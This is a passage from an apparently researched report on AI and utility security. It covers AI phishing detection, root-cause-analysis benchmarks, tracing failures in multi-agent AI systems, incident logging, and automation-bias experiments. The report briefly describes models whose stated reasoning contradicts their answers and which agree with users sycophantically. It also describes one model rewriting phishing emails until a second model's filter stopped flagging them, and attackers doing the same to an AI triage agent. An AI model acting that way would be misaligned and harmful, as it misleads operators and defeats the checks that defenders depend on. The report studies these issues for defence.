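AI can also detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, rate how suspicious 381 emails were. It caught 97.25 per cent of the 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. All ten it missed were among the 53 everyday phishing emails that the team had collected online. It caught every email written by the human experts or by AI.

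The test included only 18 genuine emails, so the absence of false alarms is weak evidence that the filter rarely flags genuine mail. A filter that wrongly flags 15 per cent of genuine mail would have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 18. The false-alarm rate matters because most mail is genuine. If a utility receives 10,000 emails and 10 are phishing, a filter that catches 97 per cent of phishing and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine mail would produce about 110 alerts, about 100 of them false. Some of the wrongly flagged emails might be urgent notices from equipment suppliers.

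Czybik and colleagues got a very different result when they tested their university's existing commercial filter on the phishing emails. It flagged 1 out of 3,949. The results differ because an ordinary filter relies heavily on known senders and known bad content, while Claude was checking for suspicious intent. They suggest that many organisations could improve their filtering considerably. Claude's advantage may not last, though. Czybik and colleagues describe earlier work in which one model rewrote its phishing emails until a second model stopped flagging them, and an attacker could do the same with whatever filter a utility buys.

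### Checks that work on a convincing message

With a call-back check, an employee doesn't have to judge whether a voice is real. The employee hangs up and rings the supposed caller on a number from the company's own directory, so even a perfect voice clone doesn't help the attacker. Many people do something similar without being told to. Of the 116 participants who kept their secrets from the bot in Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment, 48 put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call or asking for the request by email.

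The researchers did not assign anyone to use call-backs, so the experiment does not show how many of the other 124 a firm rule would have protected. Staff also have to follow the rule under pressure. Google Cloud describes attackers who use an executive's cloned voice to rush a help desk into unlocking an account. A junior employee will find it easier to refuse if the executive has to follow the same rule. At a plant, staff need to be able to make the check at two in the morning, when the supplier's engineer may be the only person who can fix a pump. A tested list of night-time numbers would help.

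With phishing-resistant login, a stolen password is not enough to get in. The employee's phone, computer or hardware key holds a secret cryptographic key and uses it to prove the employee's identity. The proof is tied to the real site's web address, so a false login page receives nothing that would work on the real site. An ordinary six-digit code lacks this protection, because an employee can type it into the false page or read it out over the phone, and the attacker can use it immediately.

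The phishing trials counted clicks and did not test whether the login would then have stopped the attacker, so they do not show how well these logins work. The case for the logins rests on their mechanism, which is strong because it does not require the employee to notice anything. Suppose that one click in fifty by the 200 staff who receive AI-personalised emails gives the attacker usable access. Training that lowers the click rate by 1.7 points would reduce the attacker's chance of getting in from 33 to 28 per cent. If better login blocked nine out of ten of the clicks that would otherwise give access, the chance would fall to 4 per cent. The nine out of ten is an assumption, but training would reduce the chance more than better login only if the login blocked a far smaller share.

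Attackers can bypass the login by persuading an employee to run malware or the help desk to register a new key. In the 2025 campaign that the North Carolina department describes, callers persuaded staff to authorise a malicious version of a legitimate product, a tactic that can work on someone who has already logged in properly. Old controllers may not support any modern login, so a utility would have to put it on the gateway that leads to them. Czybik and colleagues also recommend giving each account as little access as possible and dividing the network, so that one mistake exposes less.

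### How far a click is from an outage

In these experiments, no real attacker stole a password or disrupted a water supply. Heiding and colleagues leave what happens after a click to future work. To estimate criminals' profits, they needed the share of clicks that bring in money. They found no credible figure, so they used the rates at which visitors to shopping and other commercial websites become customers, which range from 0.6 to 7.9 per cent.

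Disrupting a plant takes more steps than stealing money. Suppose that one click in ten gives an attacker a working account, one such account in five leads to the control equipment, and one intrusion in five causes an outage that operators cannot quickly reverse. Then one click in 250 causes such an outage. If each click is a separate attempt, emails to five engineers would cause an outage about 0.2 per cent of the time at a click rate of 12 per cent, and 1.1 per cent of the time at 54 per cent. Better phishing more than quadruples the risk in this example, but halving the odds at any later step would cut it as much as halving the click rate.

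The real odds at those steps are unknown and differ from plant to plant. They may also be changing faster than the click rate, because AI that can find its way through a corporate network helps with everything after the click. An attacker also does not always have to complete every step. If a utility cannot quickly check its control network, a stolen office password could lead it to shut itself down, as happened at Colonial Pipeline.

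## Tests of AI at finding root causes, and of tracing failures inside AI systems

A utility that can quickly find out what has gone wrong may avoid a shutdown like Colonial Pipeline's. Engineers have long tried to automate this search, and AI models have recently become good at it for web services, where records are plentiful. But AI systems also fail, and their failures can be harder to trace than a broken pump.

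### How software looks for a cause

Automated root cause analysis typically has five steps:

1. **Collect telemetry.** The software gathers measurements, logs and traces (records of which program called which) from before and during the failure.
2. **Map dependencies.** It works out which components rely on which others, so that it can follow a symptom back towards its source.
3. **Find the earliest anomaly.** Causes come before effects, so the first component to behave oddly is a natural suspect.
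4. **Rank the candidates.** The software weighs timing, the size of each anomaly and each component's place on the map.
5. **Test one.** An engineer or an AI agent isolates, restarts or replaces the top suspect and sees whether the problem goes away.

Suppose a water company's scheduling server sends commands through a network switch to a pump controller and a valve controller. All of them except the switch keep logs. When the switch fails, both controllers log that commands have stopped arriving, and the server logs that it is sending commands but getting no replies.

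All three logs go wrong in the same second, so timing doesn't help. The switch may have stopped passing messages on. Or the server's network card may have failed, so that the commands it recorded as sent never left. Both explanations predict exactly the same logs:

odds after reading the logs = odds before × (chance of these logs if the switch failed ÷ chance of these logs if the card failed)

The fraction is 1, so the logs don't change the odds that the switch failed rather than the card. A more capable AI model could not learn more from them, although it might know how often switches and cards fail. A useful test would be to send a message from the pump controller to the valve controller through the switch. If the message arrives, the switch is working and the card is the most likely cause. A single log entry from the switch might have made this test unnecessary.

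Pham, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *TORAI*, call components that leave no traces "blind spots". Many diagnostic methods map the system from traces, so they never consider these components. Pham and colleagues' own method uses whatever measurements and logs exist, but it gives a missing source an anomaly score of zero, so a switch with no records at all would look healthy. Treating missing data as suspicious would not be much better, because monitoring software often crashes while the service it watches keeps running normally (*ARMOR*, 2026).

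AI agents can also miss a fault in a shared component that they could have examined. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) made a disk return occasional read errors and asked two agents, Stratus and Claude Code, to find the cause. In three runs each, both agents blamed the application's error handling, and neither proposed checking the disk.

### Early and loud anomalies can mislead

Treating the component with the earliest anomaly as the root cause is unreliable because software detects when a component's readings cross a threshold, which may be well after the component began to fail. Muhammad, Pham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* that a downstream component may react abruptly and set off its alarm first, while the true cause drifts slowly or never sets one off.

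In one experiment, an AI model did better without the rule. When Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, deleted it from the model's instructions, the model solved 19 of 78 cases instead of 11. Its typical error in estimating when a fault began fell from 700 seconds to 34. The faults in this dataset follow one another closely, so the earliest anomaly in a recording may be left over from the previous fault. That problem may be less common elsewhere, and the comparison comes from a single run.

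The largest anomaly is also an unreliable guide to the root cause. In a bank's telemetry, the true cause was among the candidates in 99 per cent of incidents but had the largest anomaly in only 8 per cent, according to *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026). Even when nothing was wrong, some signals looked abnormal more than 80 per cent of the time, which is the same problem Perrow saw in counts of causes.

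*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares how several diagnostic methods handled one failure in an online shop. The shop's inventory service became unreachable. It logged no errors, because no requests were reaching it. The shopping cart, however, logged hundreds of messages about refused connections. Two statistical methods looked for measurements that had risen, so they ranked inventory's falling request count second to last out of 373. An AI agent that wrote its own database queries started from the cart's errors, identified the service that was refusing connections, and confirmed that inventory's requests had dropped from about 1,450 a minute to none.

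AI agents often consider the true cause of a failure but then settle on another. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) reports that Qwen3.7-Plus had considered the true cause in 84 to 95 per cent of the cases where it named the wrong component. Tools that look for evidence against an agent's leading explanation may therefore help more than tools that produce further analysis.

### How well current models do

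Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) was an early benchmark, or standard set of test tasks. It contains 335 failures from three business systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry. Each question requires a model to identify one or more of the faulty component, the reason for the failure and its starting time to within a minute. A case counts as solved only if every requested answer is right. In January 2025 the best system solved 11.34 per cent of the cases.

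Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests whether models can find the root causes of 59 recorded incidents in Kubernetes, software that manages large groups of programs. A model scores zero on an incident if it misses any root cause, and loses marks if it finds them all but adds wrong ones. For example, it gets half marks if it names the only root cause and one wrong one. The best score was 47 per cent at launch in May 2026 and has since risen to 56.2 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page.

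Other researchers have tried to make the tests more realistic. Clark and colleagues test agents on a live system and add minor, unrelated faults to distract them. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) inject about sixty overlapping faults in an hour and also expect the agent to repair them. Traversal's *ORCA-Bench* has 1,079 tasks based on production systems. Traversal sells diagnostic AI, so it has an interest in showing that general-purpose models are not enough.

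| Benchmark | What earns credit | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | Every requested answer (component, reason, time) | 40% to 47%, depending on the system |
| ITBench-AA | All root causes, minus marks for extras | 56% |
| SREGym | A diagnosis that passes a checklist | 73%, or 63% with distractions |
| SRE-Marathon | Grouping alerts, locating faults and repairing them | 41 out of 100 |
| ORCA-Bench | Every root cause | 25%, or 10% for vague reports |
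| Bi and colleagues' collection | The right component as first answer | 89% |

The OpenRCA range excludes Gopal and Krishnan's score of 57 per cent on one system because they wrote the model's rules after studying some of the failures used in the test.

Bi and colleagues' result is the most impressive. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, working through the coding agent Codex, on 90 failures from eight public datasets. On its best run, it named the right component first in 89 per cent of them, compared with 39 per cent for the best conventional statistical method and 5.5 per cent for random guessing. With a different setup, the same model answered in 45 seconds with 86 per cent accuracy. The team could not afford to test the strongest Claude models, which might do better.

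The task was also easier than a night operator's. The model was given the time of the failure and the components that might be at fault, and it didn't have to explain how the component had failed. Before choosing the 90 cases, the team screened 542, kept 348 as suitable and rejected 56 because the failure had left no detectable evidence in the telemetry. Nobody could score those 56 fairly, but they are the kind of untraceable failure this report covers. If a model solved 87 per cent of the 348 and none of the 56, its accuracy across both groups would be about 75 per cent.

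The low SRE-Marathon score partly reflects the test's schedule. About six faults were active at any time, each for only four to twelve minutes, and the agent could act only once every two minutes. Few human engineers would repair much under these conditions either. But overlapping faults would make diagnosis harder even for a faster agent. In one of the three applications, 76 per cent of alerts could have come from more than one active fault.

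### Local knowledge and lucky repairs

AI models, like engineers new to a company, seem to need to learn its systems before they can diagnose failures well. Gopal and Krishnan extracted rules from failures on one installation and gave them to a model diagnosing failures on a sister installation. The model's score rose from 14 to 36 per cent. They also describe a rival system that solved between 34 and 47 per cent of OpenRCA cases with a knowledge base of troubleshooting rules, but only 10 to 16 per cent without it.

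A rigid procedure can make an agent worse at finding root causes, however. Bi and colleagues found that agents choosing their own steps did better than agents following a programmed investigation, with every model they tested both ways. In the inventory case, one programmed procedure never read the logs. A company could write down what its experienced staff know and let the model consult it, without dictating the order of the investigation.

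Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, examined 11 subsystems from three groups of benchmarks and warned that the tool with the best overall score may not be the best choice for a particular subsystem. A utility choosing a tool would therefore do better to test a few on its own past failures than to rely on average scores, provided it knows what caused those failures.

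A repair that works is weak evidence that the diagnosis was right. In Clark and colleagues' tests, agents with a wrong initial diagnosis still fixed the problem 22 to 62 per cent of the time. Some corrected themselves after the first repair failed. Others recognised a symptom and applied a familiar remedy without understanding the cause. Agents can also name the correct cause without having collected the evidence for it, and *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes three investigations in which this happened.

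### Few tests on pumps and power lines

Most of these benchmarks use online shops, banking software and similar services. Tests on industrial data are much rarer, and the results are worse. Muhammad and colleagues compared data from cloud software with data from water-treatment and building-control systems. A list of the 15 most unusual signals included the true cause in 98 to 100 per cent of the cloud cases but 35 to 64 per cent of the industrial ones.

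They attribute the gap to how industrial systems work. When researchers overload a program in a cloud test, its own processor use rises sharply. In a plant, a control loop may compensate for a faulty sensor or valve, so the faulty part looks normal while other parts behave strangely. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that control loops can hide faults in this way.

Combining several kinds of clue raised the share of industrial cases with the true cause on the list to 63–67 per cent. An AI model that chooses from the list still cannot find the true cause in the remaining cases. When the cause was on the list, a short description of the system helped a language model beat the best other method by 7 to 18 percentage points. A water company could write such a description in a day or two, so this is one of the quicker improvements to make.

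Operators constantly have to judge whether an odd reading comes from a real change in the process, a faulty instrument or corrupted data. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, tested statistical detectors and language models on this task, using 260 simulated incidents involving a tank and a heated vessel. The detectors, which were built for the task, were right 90 per cent of the time. Four language models given the detectors' evidence but not their conclusions were right 47 to 59 per cent of the time. When given only the raw readings, two of the models attributed nearly every case to a faulty instrument.

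The models were small, older ones that run on a single graphics card, so a current model would probably do better. Klymenko also developed the detectors and tested them on his own simulated faults, which favours them. His proposal is still sensible for a plant that cannot send its data to an outside company. The detectors identify the cause, and the language model only explains it in plain words. Simple rules block any explanation that names a different cause or includes a made-up number. But the detectors were wrong in 26 incidents, where the operator would have received a clear explanation of the wrong cause.

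Tests for power grids are even more limited. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) tests an agent on 39 failures in small simulated networks. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (2026) addresses accidents that look like attacks, but uses only four invented sequences of events. *EvEMTBench* (2026) is larger, but its tasks, such as detecting and classifying electrical faults, cover only part of a root cause investigation.

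Tests of AI at finding root causes need known answers, which are in short supply. Grid companies hold large archives of recorded disturbances, but most of the recordings have no labels, and *Fault Inception Detection in Real-World Disturbance Data for Power System Protection* (2026) notes that adding them by hand is expensive. Investigators of the Iberian blackout took eleven months to produce an answer.

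### When the AI is the part that failed

Suppose the water company replaces its scheduling server with four AI agents. One forecasts demand, another plans the pumping, a third sends the commands and a fourth checks the result. One night they leave the hilltop tank empty. Even with every message the agents exchanged, the engineers may struggle to tell which agent was at fault, for several reasons.

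The failure may not happen again when an engineer repeats the run. If the agents make this mistake in one run out of 20, an engineer has only about an even chance of seeing it in 14 runs, and needs 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^59). In Bi and colleagues' tests of a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, roughly a third of the cases came out right in some of three runs and wrong in others. With GPT-6.1 Sol this fell to 7 or 8 per cent, so better models may ease the problem.

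Turning off the deliberate randomness in a language model does not make its output fully repeatable. Klymenko turned it off and ran the same model on the same 260 incidents through two different pieces of connecting software, and the wording of the explanation differed in 54 incidents. Most of these differences were harmless, but in a long chain of agents, a different phrase early on could lead to a different action later. Updating the model is a much bigger change, and once the supplier withdraws the old version, nobody can repeat the run.

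The agents' own explanations are also unreliable evidence. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) deals with models whose written reasoning contradicts their final answer. A model may reason that a user's theory is wrong and then agree with the user anyway. An AI assistant might do this when an operator suggests that a bearing has seized. The paper describes an automatic judge that rejects such contradictory answers, but even reasoning that fits the answer may not be what produced it.

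### Which agent, and at which step?

Researchers have started to test whether software can identify which agent caused a multi-agent AI system to fail. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the Who&When dataset from failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems, labelling the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive mistake. The highest accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

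Those tests used older models such as OpenAI's o1. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses a larger successor called Who&When Pro. All 1,750 of the paper's test runs involve several agents, because existing methods already trace nearly all failures in single-agent runs. This is a reason for a utility to use one agent instead of several where one can do the job.

Specialised tracing software has also improved on general language models. *StepFinder* (2026) reports that a model built to analyse sequences beat the strongest language-model method by 9.5 per cent on the simpler part of Who&When, and achieved more than three times that method's accuracy on the harder part. However, StepFinder is designed to favour early steps, and *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that scores can depend heavily on where the labelled mistakes occur. If 40 per cent of them were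 at the first step, a program that always answered "step one" would score 40 per cent without reading anything. A tracing tool should therefore have to beat the best guess based on position alone.

The labels are debatable because a failure can have several causes. In the water company's case, the forecasting agent may have underestimated demand, the planner may have left no margin and the checker may have missed both mistakes. Correcting any one of them might have kept the tank full. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* found an average of 2.6 kinds of failure per run even for Gemini-3-Flash, which it describes as failing "cleanly". *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with this by asking several people to label each run and comparing software with their combined ranking of suspected causes. This resembles Dekker's objection to a single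 "true story" of an accident. A ranking is also more useful to an engineer than a single label, because the engineer can fix several weaknesses at once.

### What an AI incident record should contain

Researchers have proposed an equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder for AI agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argued for activity logs that would help investigators trace harm and connect an agent's behaviour to a user's choices. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) goes further and calls for the inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters and other software around the model. The last two rows of the table are additions suggested by the cases in earlier sections.

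| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Complete input to each model | Whether the agent received a bad instruction or a corrupted document |
| Output of each model and each surrounding program | Where the error first appeared |
| Results returned by the agent's tools | Whether the agent had a true picture of the plant |
| The user's requests and choices | Whether a person asked for the action |
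| Model version and settings | Whether engineers can repeat the run |
| Permissions and approvals | Whether a safeguard should have stopped the action |

Engineers may be able to use these records to identify a root cause, even though none of them shows why a model chose one action over another. They need only show that the failure would not have happened without that cause. Suppose an agent recommended an unsafe switching action after reading a corrupted manual. Engineers could replay the recorded inputs 20 times with the manual and 20 times without it. If the agent gives the unsafe advice 15 times with the manual and once without it, the manual is very probably a root cause. The replay requires the original model and must be run on recorded data or in a simulator.

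Logs must also be kept long enough for investigators to use them. *Visibility into AI Agents* mentions a Google arrangement that kept them for 72 hours. Half of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 went unnoticed for at least two weeks, so logs kept for three days would often be gone before anyone looked for them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, which would apply to a water supply. Because logs may hold personal information, the paper suggests sharing redacted versions at first and giving investigators fuller ones if necessary.

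### Where the help outweighs the opacity

How accurate an AI diagnosis has to be depends on how hard it is to check. Suppose that engineers need *m* hours to find a cause by themselves and *c* hours to check an AI system's suggestion, which is right with probability *a*. If they start again whenever it is wrong, the expected time is

c + (1 − a)m

This is less than *m* whenever *a* is greater than *c/m*. At a web company, checking might take ten minutes and a full investigation two hours, so a tool saves work if it is right more than 8 per cent of the time, and the 25 per cent in Traversal's benchmark would be enough. At a remote pumping station, where a check takes a two-hour drive and an investigation takes six hours, the tool must be right more than a third of the time. The formula assumes that engineers check the tool's answer and that the check exposes a wrong one.

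In cloud services with good telemetry, AI therefore already does more to explain failures than to obscure them, provided it only reads data and gives advice. The same is probably true of utilities' office networks. It is unproven in operational technology (OT), where the little evidence from industrial data is much weaker and many plants lack the records any investigator would need. Nearly a third of Dragos' cases in 2025 began as operational problems the owners could not explain, and better sensors and logging would probably help with those sooner than a better model would.

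Letting AI run equipment can cancel out the time that AI diagnosis saves. At 87 per cent accuracy, a diagnostic tool would cut the average investigation at the pumping station from six hours to about 2.8, saving around 32 hours over ten stops a year. If the company also let a group of agents control its pumps, and one failure a year took 40 hours to trace, it would lose more time than the tool saved. Nobody has measured how often such failures happen in real plants, although Amazon's disputed outage suggests that they happen in the cloud. On present evidence, giving a chain of agents control of a physical process makes failures harder to trace, and this outweighs the help AI gives in diagnosing them. That may not be true of a single agent with narrow permissions and complete logs.

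## Experiments on people handling incidents with AI advice

A diagnostic tool saves time only if people check its answers and reject the wrong ones. Researchers test whether they do by having operators or security analysts handle incidents with and without advice. Few of these experiments involve infrastructure crews, so much of the evidence comes from students, doctors and pilots.

### Control rooms

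Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues ran one of the larger control-room experiments. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, were split into four groups and operated a simulated formaldehyde plant. The first group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second also had a system that ranked alarms by importance. The third had that system plus on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus an AI system that spotted the fault early, explained its consequences and listed the steps to recover.

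In two scenarios, a failure in the nitrogen supply or its controls caused a tank to lose pressure. People with the AI reacted and recovered faster than people who had every other aid, and set off fewer alarms. The AI made little difference in the hardest scenario, where participants had to keep an overheating reactor under control for 18 minutes during a flood of alarms. Ranking the alarms seemed to reduce errors, but Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between the groups with and without ranked alarms, so one or two would look significant by chance.

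Bainbridge's review suggested that computer help is most useful when people are overloaded, but this result suggests otherwise. However, each group had only about 21 people in the final analysis, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

In 1991, researchers in Halden, Norway, tested a diagnostic program based on hand-written rules with nuclear operators in a full reactor simulator. Operators diagnosed faults better with the program, according to *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System*. INL, a US national laboratory, later tested a support system with three licensed reactor crews, which is enough to identify a confusing display but too few to measure how often crews follow bad advice. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, note that there is still little discussion of how to present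 AI diagnoses to operators.

There is less evidence from power grids. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested a tool with a single pilot participant. The tool suggests how to keep a grid within its limits if a piece of equipment fails. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes one of the first AI tools in a working grid control room, which offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines and leaves the decision to them.

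### When the advice is wrong

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the effects of correct, wrong and missing advice. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process with an aid that was right for several trials and then failed without warning. It stopped giving advice to some participants and gave wrong advice to others. Correct advice had made participants faster and more accurate. Losing it slowed them down and made them somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. A diagnostic tool that crashes may therefore do less harm than one that keeps running and gives a wrong diagnosis.

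This makes average results hard to interpret, because a trial in which the aid is nearly always right will mostly measure its benefits. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) shows how large the difference can be. Bono, who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft AI agent that sorts emails employees report as suspicious. Of 167 security analysts, 52 worked without the agent, 56 saw its verdicts and reasons, and 59 received the emails in the agent's order but did not know about it.

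Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent had made no mistakes on the emails available, so Bono added mistakes by attaching a false verdict and a plausible reason to some emails. The table compares analysts who saw the verdicts with those who worked without the agent. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Email and the agent's verdict | Emails per analyst | Analysts correct without the agent | Analysts correct with its verdicts |
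|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | 4 | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 19 | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 1 | 52% | 46% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | 1 | 83% | 54% |
| All emails | 25 | 68% | 83% |

Overall accuracy rose by 15 percentage points, but the analysts did not catch more attacks. Each analyst missed an average of 0.94 malicious emails with the agent (4 × 0.12 + 0.46) and 0.89 without it (4 × 0.18 + 0.17). The improvement came entirely from a drop in false alarms, from 7.1 to 3.2 per analyst. Fewer false alarms save a lot of work, but a manager who saw only the overall accuracy would think that the organisation had also become safer.

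Whether the agent makes an organisation safer depends on *f*, the share of malicious emails that it wrongly clears:

missed with the agent = 12% × (1 − f) + 46% × f

missed without it = 18% × (1 − f) + 17% × f

Analysts miss the same share of attacks with or without the agent when *f*, the share of malicious emails it wrongly clears, is about 17 per cent. If the agent wrongly clears 5 per cent, analysts using it miss about 14 per cent of attacks, compared with about 18 per cent without it. If an attacker rewrites emails until the agent clears half of them, analysts using it miss 29 per cent. The true break-even point may be lower than 17 per cent, because the six-point gain on correctly flagged emails could easily be due to chance.

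The analysts who used the agent did not simply copy it. They spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the analysts without it, and were not significantly more likely to misjudge a safe email when the agent wrongly flagged it. But they were much more likely to misjudge a malicious email when the agent wrongly cleared it. This is worrying for control rooms, because operators in the 2003 blackout also took a lack of alarms as a sign that nothing was wrong.

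Microsoft's product closes emails that the agent considers harmless without showing them to an analyst. Bono supports this because analysts mostly agree with the agent when it clears an email. He estimates that analysts find 3.1 to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute this way, depending on the agent's accuracy and how common attacks are. But analysts in the experiment caught 54 per cent of the emails the agent had wrongly cleared. If nobody had read those, the share of attacks caught would have fallen from about 81 to 70 per cent. A utility with few analysts might accept that loss for most mail but still have someone read messages to the engineers who have access to the control system.

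Other studies of security teams provide less evidence about what happens when the AI is wrong. In an earlier Microsoft trial, 149 novices worked about 26 per cent faster with an AI assistant and were 7 per cent more accurate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cautions that the company was evaluating its own product. The same survey describes 45 analysts who asked GPT-4 a total of 3,090 questions over ten months, or about seven each per month. They mostly wanted help interpreting evidence rather than making high-stakes decisions.

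*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a study in which 18 analysts worked with summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries written entirely by AI often left out critical details or introduced errors. Writing them together with AI saved the analysts effort and made the summaries easier to read.

### Following bad advice and refusing good advice

Accepting the false all-clears is an example of automation bias. People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice (algorithm aversion).

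How often people follow wrong AI advice varies widely between experiments. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports automation bias in 9.0 per cent of cases among the American public and 3.9 per cent among cadets at the US Military Academy. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a small pilot, mostly involving nurses, in which participants accepted 50 per cent of the wrong recommendations and rejected about 16 per cent of the right ones.

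Reported rates of automation bias vary partly because researchers divide by different totals. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a rate of 7 per cent for medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI estimate. The experts changed 38 correct judgments to wrong ones, out of 560 judgments that included cases where the AI was right. The rate would be higher if it counted only cases where the AI was wrong. The experts also corrected 29 wrong judgments after seeing the AI estimate, so by this measure the advice did slight harm on balance.

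People may reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice, even if they do so at a lower rate, because a decent tool gives more good advice than bad. Suppose an AI system diagnoses 100 faults and gets 90 right. Operators who behaved like the nurses would reject about 15 correct diagnoses and accept five wrong ones. Rejecting a correct diagnosis usually leads to some extra investigation, while accepting a wrong one could lead an operator to shut the wrong valve. Counting both as the same kind of error would again hide this difference.

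People can continue to distrust a tool even when it is very reliable. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* describes a simulated chemical-plant task in which people estimated that a highly reliable aid was right only about 75 per cent of the time. A utility that warns staff only about AI's mistakes could increase this distrust.

### Making people check

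The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct errors if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. A control-room tool should therefore show the readings that could disprove its diagnosis next to the diagnosis, so that operators don't have to search other screens for them.

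*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research in which explanations made people rely on AI too much, but reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the problem alone. Asking people to decide before they saw the AI's answer also reduced over-reliance. This approach would suit an engineer investigating a stopped pump, but an operator with a hundred alarms may not have time to form an independent view.

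Pilots also checked less when time was short. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested pilots who had to decide where to divert a flight, with and without AI. In one scenario they compared several airports in detail, which the AI made easier, but in a more urgent one they tended to check only the nearest. Decision times did not differ significantly between the AI designs. One promising approach was to support pilots' thinking before an emergency, so that the system could then confirm a plan they had already prepared.

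Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid show when its advice is less certain. An aid can also adapt its advice to the person using it. Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli had 34 air traffic controllers work with an AI system that suggested how to keep aircraft apart, and found that matching the suggestions to a controller's own style affected how the controller responded. The controllers were still reluctant to accept every suggestion without inspecting it, according to CORDIS's *Finding automation’s place within air traffic control systems*. This reluctance is useful because an aid that imitates a controller may also repeat the controller's mistakes.

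### Would experienced crews do better?

Amazu and colleagues' participants were mostly students, and the 149 people in Microsoft's earlier trial were novices. Bono's participants were professionals, but about a quarter had less than a year's experience, and all of them used the agent in only one short exercise. An analyst who uses it every day might learn which emails it gets wrong, or might stop checking its answers altogether.

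Some evidence suggests that experts resist bad advice better than non-experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while all four of the others used experts doing tasks that resembled their jobs. The evidence was much weaker in the few studies that found bias among experts doing familiar work.

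But experience protects people only partly. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that both novices and experts monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not prevent this. The two reviews are compatible if experts are better than novices at recognising a wrong answer but no more likely to look for one when busy. Time pressure can also make mistakes worse. The tumour experts changed right answers to wrong ones equally often with and without a time limit, but their errors were larger when time was limited.

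Because licensed operators are in short supply, researchers at the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, ran three large experiments on control-room tasks with novices, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full simulator. Tests of AI advice could follow the same order.

### Evidence that skills fade

These experiments are too short to test Bainbridge's prediction that operators lose skills they no longer practise. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen.

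Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. *Augmentation or erosion?* argues that the season, a longer trend or a change in the patients could explain the drop, because the study was not randomised. For example, if doctors started using AI for the patients most likely to have growths, they would find fewer in the others without having lost any skill.

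A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before they used AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. Inexperienced doctors did better with AI, but after allowing for differences between patients, the researchers found that the gain largely disappeared when the doctors stopped using it.

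The trials conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is imprecise, and is consistent with a fall to about 23 per cent, which would be nearly as large as the Polish fall. The Norwegian doctors also did their final procedures after the AI was no longer available, so they had time to regain old habits, whereas the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients. Operators at a utility whose AI system fails one night would be more like the Polish doctors, because they would have had no such time.

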